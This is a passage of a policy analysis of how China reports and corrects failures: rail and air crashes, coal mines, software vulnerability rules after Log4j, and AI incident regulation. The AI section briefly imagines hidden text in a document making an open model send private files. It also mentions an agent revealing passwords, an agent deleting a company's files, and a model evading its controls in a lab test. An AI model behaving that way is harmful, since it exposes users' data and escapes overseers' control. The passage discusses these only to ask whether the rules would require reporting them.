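The inquiry blamed a national ministry, which does not fit the idea that Beijing tolerates only news of local failures. The leadership may have found it easier to blame the ministry because it had removed the railways minister for corruption in February and no longer had reason to protect him.

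Before the inquiry finished, the government cut train speeds, paused approvals for new lines and ordered safety checks. In 2013 it abolished the railways ministry and separated the regulator from the operator. The high-speed network grew roughly fivefold over the following decade without another fatal collision between its passenger trains. That is good evidence that the railways became safer in this respect. But because lower speeds, better signals and the reorganisation came close together, nobody can say how much publicity contributed.

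### China Eastern flight 5735

On 21 March 2022 a China Eastern Boeing 737-800 dived into a hillside in Guangxi, killing all 132 people on board. International guidelines call for an initial report within 30 days and a final one ideally within a year. If the final report takes longer, investigators should issue a statement on each anniversary (The Star, *Four years after deadly China Eastern plane crash, investigators offer no answers*, 2026).

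The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC), which leads the investigation, sent its initial report to the UN's aviation agency on time. It published a summary but indicated that it would not release the report itself, according to The Vibes. In the summary, the CAAC reported finding nothing abnormal in the aircraft, the crew's licences and health checks, or the weather. Short updates in March 2023 and March 2024 added little. The CAAC published nothing on the anniversaries in 2025 and 2026.

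The CAAC probably had most of the important evidence within months. Because Boeing is American, the damaged flight recorders went to the laboratory of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which finished its report on the data in July 2022. Regan reports in *Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022* that the NTSB also recovered four recordings from the cockpit voice recorder, sent them to the CAAC and kept no copies.

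American law generally keeps the NTSB from releasing records of a foreign investigation until the other country issues its final report or two years have passed since the accident. In January 2026 a Chinese citizen requested the records under the US Freedom of Information Act, and the NTSB posted them on 1 May. They show that:

- at 29,000 feet, the switches that supply fuel to the two engines moved to "cutoff" at the same moment
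- the autopilot disengaged, and about three seconds later someone pushed the controls forward into a dive
- the control wheel moved back and forth while the aircraft rolled
- the data recorder lost power at 26,000 feet, about 23 seconds after the fuel cut

A pilot has to pull each switch up before moving it, so an accidental bump is unlikely to have moved them. Jeff Guzzetti, a former American crash investigator, told the Associated Press that the wheel movements have "the earmarks of a struggle in the cockpit" but are not conclusive, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. Tony Stanton, an aviation consultant whom Regan quotes, says the data do not prove who moved the switches or why. The voice recorder ran on a battery after the main power failed and might settle both questions, but only the CAAC can release the recording.

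*US report China Eastern jet fuel supply was off* (Shepardson and Hall, 2026) noted in May 2026 that China had still issued no full report and that its foreign ministry declined to answer a question about the American findings. The CAAC does not appear to have published a full report since.

The reason for the silence comes from a reply to an earlier request made in China. AirlineGeeks' *Report on Deadly Crash Withheld Over National Security Concerns*, relying on a Hong Kong outlet, reported in 2025 that the CAAC had refused to release an update because of risks to national security and social stability. Aviation A2Z adds that the refusal cited Article 14 of China's disclosure regulations, which exempts information that could endanger security or stability, and Article 36(3), which requires an agency to give reasons for refusing a request. The reply circulated on Chinese social media, and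 the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle could not confirm that it was authentic. Bloomberg (2026) also reports national security as the stated reason. This is therefore the best available account of the CAAC's position, but the CAAC has not stated it publicly.

The wording is at least consistent with what the CAAC's director told the industry two weeks after the crash, that flight safety is "closely associated with the stability of the whole of society" (Luo, 2022, *Regulator calls for complete flight safety*). Censors deleted detailed questions about the crash in 2022, and posts about the American data disappeared from at least two Chinese platforms in 2026.

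Many crashes outside China also go without a published explanation. *Publication of air crash probes falls short, safety advocates say* (Lampert, 2026) cites the airline association IATA as saying that investigators worldwide publish final reports for only about half of the accidents they examine under international rules. The missing report is therefore weaker evidence of political suppression than the reported refusal and the deleted posts.

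At least one change was made without a published cause. China Eastern began to require crews of two senior captains and a senior co-pilot, or two flight instructors and a senior co-pilot, according to a Chinese news report cited by Fortune (2022). The third pilot on flight 5735 had been a trainee with 556 flying hours. The airline may have wanted another experienced person present in case one pilot turned on the others, or it may just have wanted to look careful. Outsiders can't tell which, so other airlines have no good way to judge whether to copy the rule.

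If a pilot did crash the plane, the most useful lessons would concern mental health. Pilots everywhere have reason to hide an illness, because reporting it can ground them without pay for months. After a co-pilot deliberately crashed a Germanwings plane in 2015, French investigators published their final report within a year, and it discussed pilots' reasons for hiding illness at length. A similar Chinese report could show whether colleagues had seen warning signs and whether they had felt able to mention them.

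### The fall in coal mine deaths

The strongest evidence that a state can correct failures while controlling the news comes from China's coal mines. Officially, 6,995 people died in them in 2002 and 333 in 2018, even though output grew about two and a half times. Deaths per million tonnes of coal fell from 4.94 to 0.093 and have stayed near or below that level since.

These numbers are hard to trust because provinces had to keep deaths below a set limit, and mine owners could pay families to keep quiet. In July 2008 an explosion at the Lijiawa mine in Hebei killed more than 30 people. The owners and local officials hid it for nearly three months, partly by bribing journalists who had come to investigate.

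But concealment would have to be enormous to account for the whole fall. At the 2002 death rate, producing the 2018 output of about 3.6 billion tonnes would have killed some 17,700 people, 53 times the official figure. If the 2002 count was complete and officials in 2018 hid four of every five deaths, the true total for 2018 would be 1,665, and the rate would still have fallen by about nine-tenths. The real decline could also be larger than the official one, if small mines hid more deaths in the early years.

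Mine closures probably account for much of the fall in coal mining deaths. Small local mines produced roughly a third of China's coal in the early 2000s but had most of the deaths. The number of mines fell from about 25,000 in the mid-2000s to under 6,000 in 2018. The remaining mines were larger and better ventilated, and they used more machines, so fewer people worked underground.

From 2000 the central government also built a mine safety inspectorate whose officers answered to Beijing instead of to the county. In 2005 it ordered officials to give up their shares in coal mines, because many of the officials responsible for closing dangerous mines were earning money from them. Both measures targeted the collusion that Egorov and colleagues describe, but the mine closures happened over the same years, so the effect of each is hard to measure.

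Chinese reporters covered mine disasters heavily in the 2000s, and the government published inquiries into many of the worst. Rules from 2007 required companies to report a serious accident within an hour, each level of government to pass the report on within two hours, and governments to publish the outcome unless secrecy law forbade it. Coal mining is therefore evidence that correction can work under partial censorship, but not that it can work without any publicity.

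It also helped that engineers already knew how gas explosions happen and how to prevent them. Beijing didn't need a frank account of each accident to know that it should close badly ventilated mines.

### Why Chinese airlines became safer

Aviation is a better test of correction with little disclosure, because the rules described earlier forbid airlines and their staff to release safety information without permission. *China turned around its air safety record, but how safe is it?* gives counts from the Flight Safety Foundation, an American organisation, of incidents that threatened Chinese passenger flights:

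| Decade | Incidents |
|---|---|
| 1980s | 17 |
| 1990s | 31, more than half of them hijackings |
| 2000s | 15 |
| 2010s | 8 |

Flights grew many times over in this period, so the risk per flight fell much faster than the counts. From August 2010 until flight 5735, Chinese airlines flew more than 100 million hours, by the official count, without a fatal passenger crash.

This record is more trustworthy than the coal figures because a government can hardly hide an airliner crash, even if it withholds the cause. The passengers' relatives would know, there would be wreckage, and a foreign manufacturer's records would show a gap. Near misses are easier to hide, and nobody outside the CAAC can check how many occurred.

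The improvement has several plausible explanations. Chinese airlines replaced Soviet-built aircraft with Boeings and Airbuses, and American regulators and manufacturers helped to train their staff. The CAAC also made airlines analyse recorder data from ordinary flights, which could reveal a dangerously steep approach even if the pilots said nothing. Confidential reporting can't have been the main cause, because it began only in 2004, when much of the improvement was already under way. The CAAC wasn't satisfied with confidential reporting either. Thomas quotes its May 2022 appeal for whistleblowers, in which it called their reports crucial to "reversing the current unfavourable situation".

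Flying also became safer almost everywhere in these decades, partly because investigators in other countries published their findings. A Chinese airline could read an American or French accident report, follow the manufacturer's revised instructions and avoid the same mistake without disclosing anything about its own flights. The Chinese record therefore shows that an airline industry can improve while saying little in public, but not that China's would have improved if every country had kept its findings to itself. When China withholds what it knows about flight 5735, airlines elsewhere lose the kind of help that Chinese airlines received.

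### Two boat accidents and current practice

On 4 May 2025 high winds capsized four tour boats on a river in Guizhou province, throwing 84 people into the water and killing 10. Nearly all the early facts came from central state media, which got most of them from local authorities, according to *Breaking Beijing's Script* (Parete, 2025) from the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media. Xinhua's first report led with Xi Jinping's instructions for the rescue.

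Parete traces this practice to 2008, when the leadership adopted a policy called "public opinion channelling". Officials had learned that total silence left room for rumours. They now release selected facts quickly through central media, order commercial reporters away from the scene and focus coverage on the rescue. The public soon learns that an accident has happened and how many people died, but has much more trouble finding out why.

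One Shanghai outlet still reported that managers of the scenic area had ignored an orange weather alert. If so, the people best placed to prevent the accident already had the warning, and another reporting channel would have helped only if it gave someone the power to stop the boats. Other boat operators could also learn a practical lesson from this report, which they could not from the coverage of the rescue.

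Official inquiries can fill some of the gap later. On 17 February 2026 a pleasure boat capsized in Yunnan, the province next to Guizhou, and four tourists died. Eight months later the province released a report, which found that the boat was illegally assembled and had technical defects from modifications, and that the company had neither trained the driver nor required passengers to wear life jackets. Xinhua's *China's Yunnan releases investigation report on fatal pleasure boat capsizing* (2026) says that investigators recommended criminal proceedings against two people and referred 17 officials for discipline. It mentions no wider check of similar boats, so it doesn't show whether they were made safer.

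The authorities aren't this open about every accident. A plane crash in the capital is a more sensitive subject for them than a badly built boat in a provincial town. On 26 June 2026 a small plane hit Beijing's tallest skyscraper, injuring 13 people. AsiaNews' *China offers no explanation after plane crashes into Beijing skyscraper* reports that information about the crash vanished from social media within hours.

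### Which failures were corrected

These cases show no neat link between publishing what went wrong and correcting it. The government published a frank account of the Wenzhou train crash, withheld one for the crash of flight 5735, and improved airline safety for two decades under rules that restrict disclosure. Three other features seem to match the pattern of corrections somewhat better.

| Case | Many similar events to learn from | Evidence outside local officials' control | Remedy already known | Result |
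|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal mines | Yes | Central inspectors | Yes | Large fall in deaths |
| Airlines before 2022 | Yes | Flight recorders, foreign manufacturers | Yes | Large fall in risk |
| Wenzhou | No | Passengers' posts | Yes | No similar collision in the next decade |
| SARS | No | Cases abroad, one surgeon's letter | Partly | New reporting system, which hospitals bypassed in 2019 |
| Start of COVID-19 | No | Leaked notices | No | Warnings delayed by weeks |
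| Flight 5735 | Few, worldwide | American copy of the flight data | Partly | New crew rule at one airline |

The successes came where Beijing wanted the problem fixed and already knew roughly how to fix it. The disease reporting system did worst with new diseases, when a doctor had to say that an unusual group of patients might matter and local officials could still tell the hospital to wait. Some AI failures, such as crashes involving driver assistance, resemble mine accidents because they are frequent and physical. A new kind of fault in a widely used model would be more like the first Covid cases in Wuhan.

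Who was to blame explains less about whether findings are published than the formal models would suggest. The government published the Wenzhou inquiry's findings even though they embarrassed a national ministry, while the CAAC has withheld its findings on flight 5735, where the evidence points to someone in the cockpit.

Six cases can't establish any of this. Several overlap, since COVID-19 tested the system set up in response to SARS, and flight 5735 and the earlier safety record both come from aviation. Anyone who already knows the results can also find features that match them. As with the Soviet accidents, the list leaves out failures that the authorities fixed early or hid completely.

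## China's software vulnerability rules, under which the state is told first

Software vulnerabilities are easier to track than accidents because companies and governments list them in public databases with dates. Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days, often before a fix exists. Unlike China's 2025 measures on cybersecurity incidents, this duty applies before anyone has been harmed, so it is a rare example of compulsory hazard reporting in a state that controls publication.

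### How disclosure usually works

Security researchers normally practice coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and then one of them publishes the flaw. They wait for the fix so that attackers don't learn of the flaw first, and they publish it so that users know why they need to update.

The Log4j flaw shows both the practice and its limits. Log4j is free software that records what a program is doing, and developers have built it into thousands of products. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company, found that attackers could take over a computer by getting Log4j to record a specially written message. On 24 November 2021 the engineer reported this by e-mail to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that supports Log4j.

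*Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that the US government set up, reconstructs what followed. Apache's volunteers worked on the fix in public, as open-source projects often do, and had a test version by 6 December. Three days later a Chinese security company posted about the flaw on WeChat, perhaps after studying the test version. The Alibaba engineer alerted Apache, which released the fix the next day, earlier than planned. Within five days one internet company was seeing 400 attempted attacks per second.

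The secrecy mostly held for two weeks. The board found no confirmed attacks from before the WeChat post, only some activity in early December that looked like someone testing the engineer's example.

### What the 2021 rules require

China's industry ministry, internet regulator and police ministry issued the vulnerability rules together. Duan and Xie, in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, set out the duties of a company that provides a hardware or software product. It must:

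- check a suspected flaw immediately and repair it "in a timely manner"
- file the flaw on the industry ministry's platform within two days
- notify the supplier if the flaw is in a component from another company
- warn users and other manufacturers who need to act, and help them if necessary

A company that refuses to correct a violation of the rules faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. A 2019 draft, translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Rules for Managing Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Published in Draft Form* (2019), would have given companies 90 days to repair products and 10 days to repair online services. The final rules set a firm deadline for reporting vulnerabilities to the state but not for repairing them.

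People who find flaws in other companies' products may not publish them before the maker has acted. If they think earlier publication is necessary, they must assess the case with the maker and report it to the industry and police ministries. They may not exaggerate the danger or publish tools for attackers, and during major national events they need the police ministry's approval to publish any flaw. When they publish a flaw, they must include a fix or precautions.

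Much of this turns ordinary good practice into law, but the restriction on telling foreigners goes further. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* quotes the ban on giving unpublished details to "overseas organizations or individuals other than network product providers". A Chinese researcher can therefore tell Microsoft about an unpublished flaw in Windows, but not a foreign university or another government's emergency response team.

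Specialists disagree about who has to report within two days. According to Linklaters' *US-China Tech*, the deadline binds only product providers, including the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, while businesses that only run a network or website are encouraged to tell the maker. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says companies must also report flaws in products they use. On either reading, a researcher who tells a Chinese maker about a flaw is in effect telling the ministry too, because the maker must pass it on.

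The European Union also requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities early, but only those that attackers are already exploiting, as Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* sets out. China's rules have no such condition, so the state also receives reports of flaws that no attacker is known to have found.

### What happened to Alibaba Cloud

The Chinese government told the American board that Alibaba notified the industry ministry about Log4j on 13 December, 19 days after the engineer wrote to Apache and three days after the fix came out. On 22 December Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing cyber threat information. *MIIT suspends Alibaba Cloud as cybersecurity partner* (Ma, 2021), in the state-run China Daily, attributes this to sources close to the ministry. The ministry made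 no public statement, according to *Apache Log4j bug* in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Alibaba stood to lose official recognition of its security work and possibly some business.

Alibaba Cloud said that it had not at first realised how serious the flaw was and that its engineer had followed industry practice, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba concedes it was slow to report software bug* (2021). The rules allowed the engineer to tell Apache. The reported complaint was that Alibaba had not also told the ministry promptly. Alibaba did not make Log4j, so it isn't obvious that it had to, though it may have had to if its own products contained the software. The board asked the Chinese government about the sanction and got no answer.

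The board worried that the case would discourage researchers from reporting flaws to makers, though it had no evidence that it had. More likely, the case has led companies to tell the ministry about anything that might fall under the rules, because the duty is unclear and they risk a real penalty if they don't report.

If Alibaba had reported within two days, the ministry would have known about the flaw two weeks before the fix was available. It could have told power companies and banks to delete the faulty component or block suspicious outgoing connections, which defenders elsewhere did later. Those two weeks would also have been useful to spies, because the flaw was easy to exploit and affected systems worldwide. Warning organisations would have conflicted with spying, because each one warned would have made a leak more likely, and a leak would have led the spies' targets to protect themselves.

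### Who sees the reports

Cary and Del Rosso traced where a report goes after a company files it. The industry ministry must share it with the police ministry and with the national computer emergency team, which runs its own vulnerability database. That database gives information to partner organisations so they can protect their customers. The partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. They also include a military contractor connected to the hacking of Anthem, an American health insurer.

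Cary told The Record that this was like making American companies report flaws to the country's civilian cybersecurity agency, then telling the CIA and the National Security Agency to partner with that agency on the database.

The Ministry of State Security also has its own database, and the 2021 rules encourage people to report flaws to it. In 2023 the ministry had 151 partner companies, which had to supply flaws to keep their status. Cary and Del Rosso calculate that the membership requirements oblige these companies to provide at least 1,955 flaws a year in total, including at least 141 critical ones. The ministry doesn't publish what it actually receives.

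This is good evidence that intelligence officers can get the reports, but not that they use them for hacking. Insurance Journal (2025) describes a leaked chat in which employees of i-Soon, a Chinese security company, mentioned asking the police ministry for flaws that researchers had found at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. That is closer to evidence of hacking use, but those flaws came from a contest, not from compulsory reports. Cary and Del Rosso also cite a 2022 report in which Microsoft described a rise in Chinese hacking groups' use of zero-days, flaws that have no fix yet, and called it a "likely" result of the rules. They caution that less than a year of data is not enough to establish a trend.

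### Publication delays and altered dates

Suspicion of the intelligence ministry's database predates the 2021 rules. In 2017 Recorded Future, an American security company, compared how long that database and the US national database each took to list a flaw after someone disclosed it online. Recorded Future's *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence* gives the results.

| Delay before listing | Chinese database | US database |
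|---|---|---|
| Average | 13 days | 33 days |
| Time to list 75% of flaws | 6 days | 20 days |
| Time to list 90% of flaws | 18 days | 92 days |

By these measures the Chinese database was much better. Recorded Future then looked for exceptions, meaning flaws that the American database had listed within six days but the Chinese one had taken more than twice its average delay to list. It found 268 among more than 17,000 flaws in both databases, or about 1.6%. Some of the delayed flaws were dangerous, and the company concluded that the ministry had probably been checking whether its hackers could use them.

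When the company looked again in February 2018, someone had changed the publication dates of 267 of the 268 flaws. The new dates were on average 57 days earlier and roughly matched or preceded the American ones. The dates of 72 of 75 newer exceptions had also been changed, but the company found no changes in a sample of ordinary entries.

Whoever made the changes evidently wanted to hide the delays. Recorded Future says the only logical explanation is an attempt to hide the ministry's vetting, which goes a bit far, since officials might instead have been embarrassed by slow work. The choice of flaws still makes vetting the more likely explanation.

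The people most at risk from these delays were probably in China and nearby countries, because the flaws were already public elsewhere. The American database listed one flaw on 12 April 2017, but the Chinese database didn't list it until 7 June. A company that relied on the Chinese database and was attacked in May would have had no warning. The altered Chinese entry was dated 13 April, so an investigator could have blamed the company for ignoring a warning. Recorded Future could prove the alteration because it had kept screenshots of the original entries.

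### Fewer published flaws after 2021

The emergency team's database published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations, each year from 2018 to 2020. In 2022 it published ten. Some decline was expected because the new rules forbid publishing a flaw before a fix is available. But Cary and Del Rosso argue that if the industry ministry had told manufacturers about the flaws, the manufacturers would have released fixes and the flaws would have appeared in the database after a delay. They conclude that manufacturers of industrial equipment probably weren't hearing about the flaws. Slow repairs could explain part of the decline, and one year is a short period to judge by.

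The other evidence comes from a single foreign company that was reporting flaws in its own products to the ministry. The company said that the ministry had sent it no reports of flaws others had found in its products, and that reports from China had fallen significantly. Even a broader fall would not necessarily be due to the Chinese rules. An earlier Atlantic Council study found that Chinese companies under US trade restrictions were already reporting far fewer flaws before 2021. Since 2022, American companies have also needed a licence to discuss vulnerabilities with Chinese entities linked to the government, according to Linklaters.

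Nobody appears to have published a count of the flaws Chinese researchers reported to foreign makers from 2024 to 2026, so it is unclear whether the fall was widespread or whether it lasted. Publication in China has not stopped altogether. VPN Central's *China's CNVD CNNVD Databases Create Vulnerability Disclosure Gaps* summarises a later comparison by Bitsight, another security company, which found that the emergency team's database listed some flaws months before Western databases did.

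### Faster repair or a supply for spies?

On a favourable reading, the rules give the government quicker and fuller knowledge of dangerous flaws and make companies repair them. Many Chinese technology companies had poor security, and the rules oblige them to accept reports, fix flaws and warn users. The ministry's database for mobile apps has a team that helps companies with repairs. Cary and Del Rosso, who are otherwise critical, think the system could have an advantage over the American one if security companies can see all the reports, because those companies could learn to detect attacks before a fix exists. Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that security companies have this access.

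Critics of the rules say the main beneficiaries are the security services. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* says the rules give the state "first access and control" over unfixed flaws. Another risk doesn't depend on the government's motives. Katie Moussouris, an American specialist in vulnerability disclosure, told The Record that a central store of unfixed flaws is worth stealing, and that it would be just as dangerous if other countries built one.

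Cary and Del Rosso also doubt that early collection does much for defence, because in one American data set from 2018 and 2019, software makers fixed flaws an average of nine days after learning of them. But quick repairs also limit what spies can do, although they can still use a flaw against anyone who has not installed the fix.

Both readings can be true, since one ministry may be helping a company repair a flaw while another exploits it abroad. Researchers have documented the intelligence services' access in detail, but how long Chinese companies take to fix flaws is unknown. The claim that the rules speed up repair is therefore plausible but untested. Testing it would require repair times from before and after September 2021.

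### What carries over to AI

The nearest AI equivalent to Log4j is an open model, which anyone may download and run. Apache had no list of Log4j's users, and the developer of an open model usually has no complete list either. Hidden text in a document might, for example, make a Chinese company's open model send private files to a stranger, which would put users abroad at risk too. Under an equivalent rule, a company that learned of this flaw would have to tell the ministry within two days and warn the users who needed to act, but it might not be able to reach those abroad.

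The existing rules probably cover ordinary bugs in the software that runs a model. They fit problems in a model's behaviour less well, because these may have no complete fix.

| Fault | What a repair looks like | How it reaches users |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in the software that runs a model | A new version | Each user installs it |
| Harmful behaviour in a model that the company hosts | Retraining or a filter, which may only make the behaviour rarer | The company changes it for everyone |
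| Harmful behaviour in an open model | A new model, which may only make the behaviour rarer | Each user replaces their copy and anything they built from it |

Even Log4j needed several further updates as researchers found related flaws, but users could check which version they had. If a company reduces a model's rate of dangerous answers from one in a hundred attempts to one in a thousand, someone must decide whether that counts as fixed. A ban on publishing before the repair would have no clear end, and the company or the ministry could keep a fault secret indefinitely by saying that work was continuing. A rule for AI would need a date after which researchers could publish anyway.

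The ban on telling foreign organisations could also do more damage in AI than in software. A trick that defeats one company's model may work on others, so developers benefit from sharing what they find. A Chinese researcher could tell each foreign company about its own model, but could not give the unpublished details to a foreign research group that tests many models.

The conflict between fixing flaws and using them to spy would affect only some AI failures. An intelligence service could use a method for making an AI agent reveal passwords, and might prefer that nobody fixed it. A chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine is no use for spying, so the state has less reason to keep that failure secret, but the vulnerability rules probably don't require anyone to report it.

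## What AI incident rules in China and similar states require

China has no single law on AI incidents. A company whose chatbot fails may have duties under the privacy law and the rules on AI-generated content and cybersecurity incidents. A non-binding guide also covers AI emergencies. Most of the information goes to the authorities, and none of these documents requires the company to publish an account of what went wrong.

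### Reporting illegal content

The AI-specific duties mostly concern what a system produces. China's rules on "deep synthesis", its term for software that generates or alters text, images, sound and video, took effect in January 2023. Duan's *China AI Note* lists them among the binding laws that apply to AI. A provider that discovers illegal or harmful material must deal with it, keep records and report it to the internet regulator. If someone has used the service to spread false information, the provider must also act to refute it.

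Rules on generative AI followed in August 2023. A provider that finds illegal content must stop producing it, remove it, correct the model by retraining or similar means, and tell the authorities. It must also report anyone who uses the service for illegal activities. A draft gave companies three months to retrain a model, but the final rules set no deadline for repairs, and neither do the rules on software vulnerabilities.

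Neither set of rules sets a minimum size for incidents, so a single illegal answer to a single user is in principle reportable, though companies are unlikely to report every one. "Illegal" also covers a lot. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) explains that providers must show that their models uphold "core socialist values" and avoid discrimination. A regulator's count of these reports might therefore include both political jokes and instructions for fraud.

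Chinese regulation also exempts research and the open release of models, and focuses on companies that provide AI services, according to Chinese legal and industry experts writing in *Science*. Their article is summarised in AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI. The reporting duties would therefore usually not cover a dangerous failure in a laboratory.

### Reporting cybersecurity incidents

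The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued broader measures that took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply to anyone who owns or manages a network in China or provides services through one, which should include nearly every company that offers a chatbot. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains that the underlying duties already existed in other laws. The measures standardise the deadlines, procedures and contents of reports.

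Under the definition in Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, an incident is an event that harms a network, an information system or the data and applications in it, and has a bad effect on the country, society or the economy. The definition covers events caused by human factors or software defects as well as attacks, but it excludes near misses because it requires actual harm.

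There are four levels of severity, and companies must report the top three. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) sets out the thresholds, any one of which is generally enough. These are some of them:

| Level | People whose data leaked | Direct economic loss | Views of illegal content on a hacked site |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (no report) | Under 1 million | Under 5 million yuan | Under 10,000 |
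| Relatively large | 1 million | 5 million yuan | 10,000 |
| Major | 10 million | 20 million yuan | 100,000 |
| Particularly major | 100 million | 100 million yuan | 1 million |

On this scale, 10,000 views or 1,000 reposts of an illegal message on a hacked website are as serious as a leak of a million people's data. This makes sense if the purpose is to protect public order, but it's an odd way to rank harm to individuals.

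The reporting deadline depends on whose system the incident affects. If the incident is severe enough, officials must then pass the report to the national authorities within a fixed time.

| Affected system | First report | Onward report if the incident is major or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Critical information infrastructure, such as systems that run a power grid | Within 1 hour, to the department that protects it and the police | Within 30 minutes, to the national authorities |
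| Central government body or its affiliate | Within 2 hours, to its own cyberspace office | Within 1 hour, to the CAC |
| Any other operator | Within 4 hours, to the provincial cyberspace office | Within 1 hour, to the CAC |

### A leaking chatbot

Suppose an online shop discovers at 09:00 that a bug in its chatbot has been showing customers other people's names, addresses and orders, exposing the data of 12 million people. That number makes the incident major, so the shop must tell the provincial cyberspace office by 13:00. If the shop reports at 13:00, the office must tell the CAC by 14:00.

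The first report can be short. It must identify the system and give the time, place, type and level of the incident, its effects, and what the shop has done about it. The shop can send the likely cause, further risks and clues for investigators later. China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, an English translation of the measures, allows 24 hours for these details, but Mayer Brown and Zhong Lun both say the shop must supply them promptly. Within 30 days of resolving the incident, the shop must submit a final report on the cause, the damage, who was responsible, the repairs and the lessons.

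If the system counted as critical information infrastructure, the first report would be due by 10:00 and the national authorities would hear by 10:30. If the leak exposed only 900,000 people's data, the shop might not have to report it under these measures. It would still have to if, for example, the loss reached 5 million yuan or the leak included "important data", a legal category for data whose exposure could threaten national security or the public interest.

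The privacy law fills part of this gap. A company must notify the authorities when personal data leaks, and it must also notify the people affected unless it has effectively prevented harm. The shop's customers may therefore learn of the leak even if no newspaper reports it.

Thresholds that apply to each company separately could miss a fault in a widely used model. If 50 companies each ran a copy of the same open model, and each copy leaked 100,000 people's data, the fault would have exposed up to 5 million people without any company reaching the one-million threshold. The measures require companies to have contracts that oblige their technical suppliers to report incidents to them, but they don't require a supplier to warn its other customers. The vulnerability rules might help if the cause were an ordinary software bug.

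The CAC could combine the reports it does receive, and the final reports would give it useful information on causes and repairs. But the measures do not require it to publish totals, individual cases or lessons. Incidents involving state secrets go through a separate procedure.

### Penalties and leniency

The measures set no fines of their own and refer to other laws. Zhong Lun warns that if a failure to report also breaks the privacy law, the company could be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover. That limit is at least 100 times the maximum of 500,000 yuan under the vulnerability rules. Penalties are heavier if a company delays, omits or falsifies a report and serious harm results.

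Companies have an incentive to report because the authorities may reduce or waive the penalty for one that took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan, limited the damage and reported on time. Officials decide whether to grant this leniency, and it depends on how the whole company behaved, whereas an American pilot can meet the conditions for a waiver almost alone.

Officials who fail to pass on a report are also liable. This addresses the problem in the leaked prefecture e-mails, where a propaganda department withheld complaints from the province. But liability deters officials only if someone else can discover that a report is missing. The short deadlines help a little because they leave less time to agree on a cover-up, but they don't work if an official never logs the first call.

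### The guide to AI emergencies

In September 2025, TC260, China's standards committee for cybersecurity, released an emergency response guide specifically for generative AI. Digital Policy Alert dates the draft to December 2024. AI Safety in China describes three types of incident:

- **content security**, meaning harmful or illegal output, including advice on hacking
- **data security**, such as leaks, tampering and the poisoning of training data
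- **cyberattacks**, such as altering a model or overloading a service

MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports ten categories of incident. Zhang and colleagues also report ten and trace them to the national cybersecurity standard, which the CAC's measures draw on too. The three types seem to be a simpler grouping of the AI failures the guide describes.

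The guide also has four levels. A company judges severity by the importance of the affected service and data, the business loss and the harm to society. Level 1 includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security, and level 2 includes a mass leak of sensitive personal data. The shop's leak would probably be level 2 if the data counted as sensitive, which matches its "major" rank under the measures.

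Under the guidance, companies should monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time. When something goes wrong, they should classify the incident, contain it by suspending the service or retraining the model, and notify regulators. Afterwards they should audit what happened and share what they learned. This is closer to a full incident reporting system than anything in the content rules, but it is only guidance, and the company controls the monitoring.

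The guide's examples make its priorities fairly clear. Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) names the guide after its censorship function. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that China's generative AI standards reflect leaders' worries about output the Communist Party considers objectionable. Trivium's label is somewhat narrow, because the guide also covers data leaks and attacks on models. But AI Safety in China found no mention of loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways that people can no longer direct or stop.

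Applying these instruments to particular failures gives uneven results:

| Failure | Would a Chinese provider have to report it? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot writes a banned political text | Yes, whatever the scale |
| A user commits fraud with a chatbot | Yes, once the provider discovers it |
| A chatbot leaks 2 million people's data | Yes, usually within four hours |
| An AI agent deletes a company's files | Only if the damage reaches a threshold, such as a loss of 5 million yuan |
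| A chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and a patient is harmed | Probably not under these rules, though health regulations may apply |
| A model evades its controls in a laboratory test and causes no damage | No |

These answers are inferences from the rules, and a regulator could read "illegal content" broadly enough to include dangerous medical advice. Still, several of the failures most likely to recur in other companies' products are in the lower half of the table.

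Rules on AI companions, in force since 15 July 2026, come closer to covering harm to users' health. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that in high-risk situations, such as when a user is suicidal, a provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. A draft would have required a human to take over the conversation. Alerting a guardian may save that user's life, but regulators and other companies won't learn from this that the same chatbot has encouraged many users to harm themselves.

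### Does China have an AI reporting mandate?

Wei and Heim counted China and the European Union as the only jurisdictions that had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. They included China because of its 2023 generative AI rules, which require channels for user complaints and reports of illegal content. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* lists the EU, California and New York, and states that no other jurisdiction required or encouraged AI-specific reporting as of May 2026.

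Most of the disagreement is about what counts as an incident. China has no general duty to report the harms in the OECD's definition of an AI incident, such as injury. Its binding AI rules do require reports of illegal output and illegal use, and some of those reports will describe incidents that meet the OECD's definition, such as fraud. The cybersecurity measures, which don't mention AI, cover some other incidents.

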